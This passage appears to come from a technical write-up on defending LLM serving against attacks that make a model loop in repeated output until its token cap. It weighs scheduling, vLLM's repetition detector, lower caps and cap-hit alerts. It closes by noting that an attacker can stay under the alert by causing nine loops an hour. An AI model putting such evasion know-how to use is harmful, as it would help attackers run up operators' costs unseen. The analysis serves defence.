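Schedulers that only choose which request starts next can't free a slot that a 32,000-token loop will hold for 640 seconds, whereas a 200-token cap frees it after four seconds. Schedulers that pause long answers can also free the slot, but the server must then store the paused answer's cache or recompute it later.

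Fair scheduling also doesn't reduce the bill when no one else is waiting, because it holds an attacker back only when other users need the server. It allocates shares by account, so an attacker with many accounts gets many shares. For the captioning app, it would mainly reduce delays to other people's captions during busy periods.

### Stopping when the text repeats

vLLM's current documentation describes a setting, off by default, that ends an answer early when a pattern of tokens repeats. The operator chooses the minimum and maximum pattern length and how many repeats to allow. The documentation has included this setting since at least version 0.18.0.

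If the detector stopped output after ten copies, a loop of a 20-token sentence would end after about 200 tokens. On a coding assistant with a 32,000-token cap, this would free the slot after four seconds instead of 640 seconds. In the captioning app, the 200-token cap would end the answer at the same point, so the detector would add almost nothing.

The detector misses loops whose repeated passage is longer than the longest pattern it looks for, and it probably also misses lists in which one word keeps changing. A coding assistant would need a generous limit to allow for legitimate repetition.

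### Alerts on answers that reach the cap

The company can also count how many captions reach the cap. At the illustrative accident rate used earlier, fewer than one an hour would do so by accident, while the attack would cause 225 an hour. An alert set at ten an hour would go off within three minutes of the attack starting, though a faulty model update could also trigger it.

The company would have to measure the normal rate again after lowering the cap, because a few detailed photographs may need more than 200 tokens. It should also watch the average answer length, since some attacked answers stop just before the cap. The provider should keep a separate count for each customer, because 5,400 loops a day could go unnoticed in the total traffic of a large service.

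An attacker can avoid this alert by causing no more than nine loops an hour. At the app's 4,000-token cap, that would add $8.64 a day to the bill. Lowering the cap to 200 tokens would reduce this to 43 cents a day.
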